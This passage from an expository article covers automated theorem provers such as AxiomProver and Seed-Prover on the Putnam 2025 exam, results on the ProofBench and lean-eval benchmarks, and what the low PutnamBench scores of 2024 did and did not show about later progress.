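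The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 was a cleaner test. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor gave the company the problems only after each half of the exam had begun. Its program, AxiomProver, had proved eight of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the exam. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records that the program solved the other four over the following days.

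Problem A4 required the kind of invention that the provers of 2024 had failed to produce. The task was to find the smallest k for which there are 2,025 real k × k matrices such that A_i and A_j commute (A_iA_j = A_jA_i) exactly when i = j or the two are neighbours in a circle. Two of Axiom's mathematicians had constructions for up to ten matrices but no general one. AxiomProver's solution used vectors and projections, neither of which appears in the problem. It assigned each matrix a unit vector and made the matrix the projection onto the line through that vector. Two such projections commute only if their lines are the same or perpendicular. It was therefore enough to find 2,025 vectors in three-dimensional space such that only neighbours are perpendicular. Such vectors exist, and the answer is 3.

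A2 shows how a proof can accumulate lemmas that contain no new idea. Contestants had to find the largest a and the smallest b such that

a·x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b·x(π − x)

for every x from 0 to π. At x = π/2, the second inequality becomes 1 ≤ bπ²/4, so b must be at least 4/π². To show that this value works everywhere, put x = π/2 + y. The inequality then becomes

cos y ≤ 1 − 4y²/π².

A graph makes this obvious, and a student can prove it with some calculus. The corresponding lemma was the largest part of AxiomProver's proof, which has 26 theorems and 556 lines. The whole proof took 185 minutes and 6 million tokens.

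The problems that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for AxiomProver. Axiom reports that nearly everyone at the company failed to solve A6, a problem about divisibility by powers of 2, while AxiomProver solved it in five hours with a clumsy calculation. For the counting problem A5, the program used the same idea as the mathematicians but needed 518 minutes and 2,054 lines to write it out. A5 was also the only problem that Seed-Prover 1.5 failed to solve.

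Seed-Prover 1.5 proved the other 11 within nine hours, which gave it 92% of the new exam, compared with 88% of the older problems in PutnamBench. If it had depended heavily on memorized solutions, one would expect a clear drop. Twelve problems are a small sample, and the developers allowed up to 40 GPU-days per problem instead of 10, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed. But memorized solutions were not necessary for success at this level.

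### What provers can do in late 2026

By 29 October 2026, three general models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, had proved all 100 problems on ProofBench, and four others, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had proved 99. Vals AI takes the problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in subjects such as measure theory and algebraic geometry. The problems are private, and the models have no internet access during the test. The cheapest of the seven, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost 23 cents per problem and took less than five minutes on average.

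Lean-eval is a harder test than ProofBench, which is nearly saturated. It is a public leaderboard on Lean's website for theorems that can be stated mostly with mathlib's existing definitions but are hard to prove formally. Most already have informal proofs. The organiser wanted the first set to consist mostly of theorems that the leading public models, and simple systems built on them, could not prove.

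Axiom Prover now leads the Lean leaderboard with 264 solved problems. One is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set in space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension 3. Another is Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional space is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to a sphere. The benchmark has no natural end, because anyone can submit harder problems for future releases. It doesn't test the important ability to write proofs that mathematicians would want to keep in a library, because any correct solution counts, however unreadable.

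In 2026, the prover AlphaProof Nexus resolved long-standing open problems in research mathematics, and lean-eval lists a Lean solution by Axiom Prover to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.

### What follows from a low score

The 2024 results were good evidence about the systems that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested. With those models and budgets, the provers could solve almost none of the problems, and the formal statements contained too few errors to account for the low success rate. Anyone who needed a Putnam-level proof in the summer of 2024 could reasonably have concluded that these tools would not produce one.

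The low success rates were poor evidence of how long provers would keep failing at most problems. In October 2024, the step prover InternLM2.5-StepProver had solved 6 problems in Lean, and by February 2025 Self-Play Theorem Prover had solved 8. At two problems every four months, the remaining 636 would have taken more than a century. Aleph finished the benchmark 18 months later. Scores near zero are especially bad for forecasting because a prover can improve a great deal before its score rises. If a proof needs ten difficult steps, a prover that improves from usually managing three to managing six still cannot complete it.

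Nor did the scores reveal a limit of the basic approaches. Most of them have successors that work in broadly the same way and solve far more:

| Approach | Result in 2024 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes tactics for a tree search | ReProver, 0 of 640 | AlphaProof, 56.1% |
| Informal proof, then a formal sketch | Draft, Sketch, and Prove, 4 of 640 | Hilbert, 462 of 660 |
| Model writes whole proofs | GPT-4o, 1 of 640 in Lean | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 49 of 658 |
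| General model works with feedback from Lean | COPRA, 1 of 640 | General coding agents, 213 |

The table shows that a design with a near-zero score could still be developed to solve many more problems. It doesn't prove that ReProver or COPRA would have succeeded with more computation, because the successors add a good deal to the original designs. Reap, a small step prover, still solved only about 3% in 2026.

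Tsoukalas and colleagues were mostly careful about this distinction. They wrote that symbolic tools in Coq were "not yet capable" of handling the problems, and Tsoukalas (2024) called the benchmark "a hard open challenge for the research community" in the forum announcement. Their prediction that progress would require significant breakthroughs is harder to judge. They were right that lemmas and planning would be important, but "breakthroughs" could suggest a long wait, and the success rate on the benchmark rose from under 8% to over 50% between April and July 2025.

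The low scores have held up better for purely symbolic tools, since the later provers that did well on PutnamBench all rely on language models. The failures of 2024 still don't establish a permanent limit. A hammer's difficulty with inventing witnesses and lemmas is a better reason to expect little from it when it works alone.
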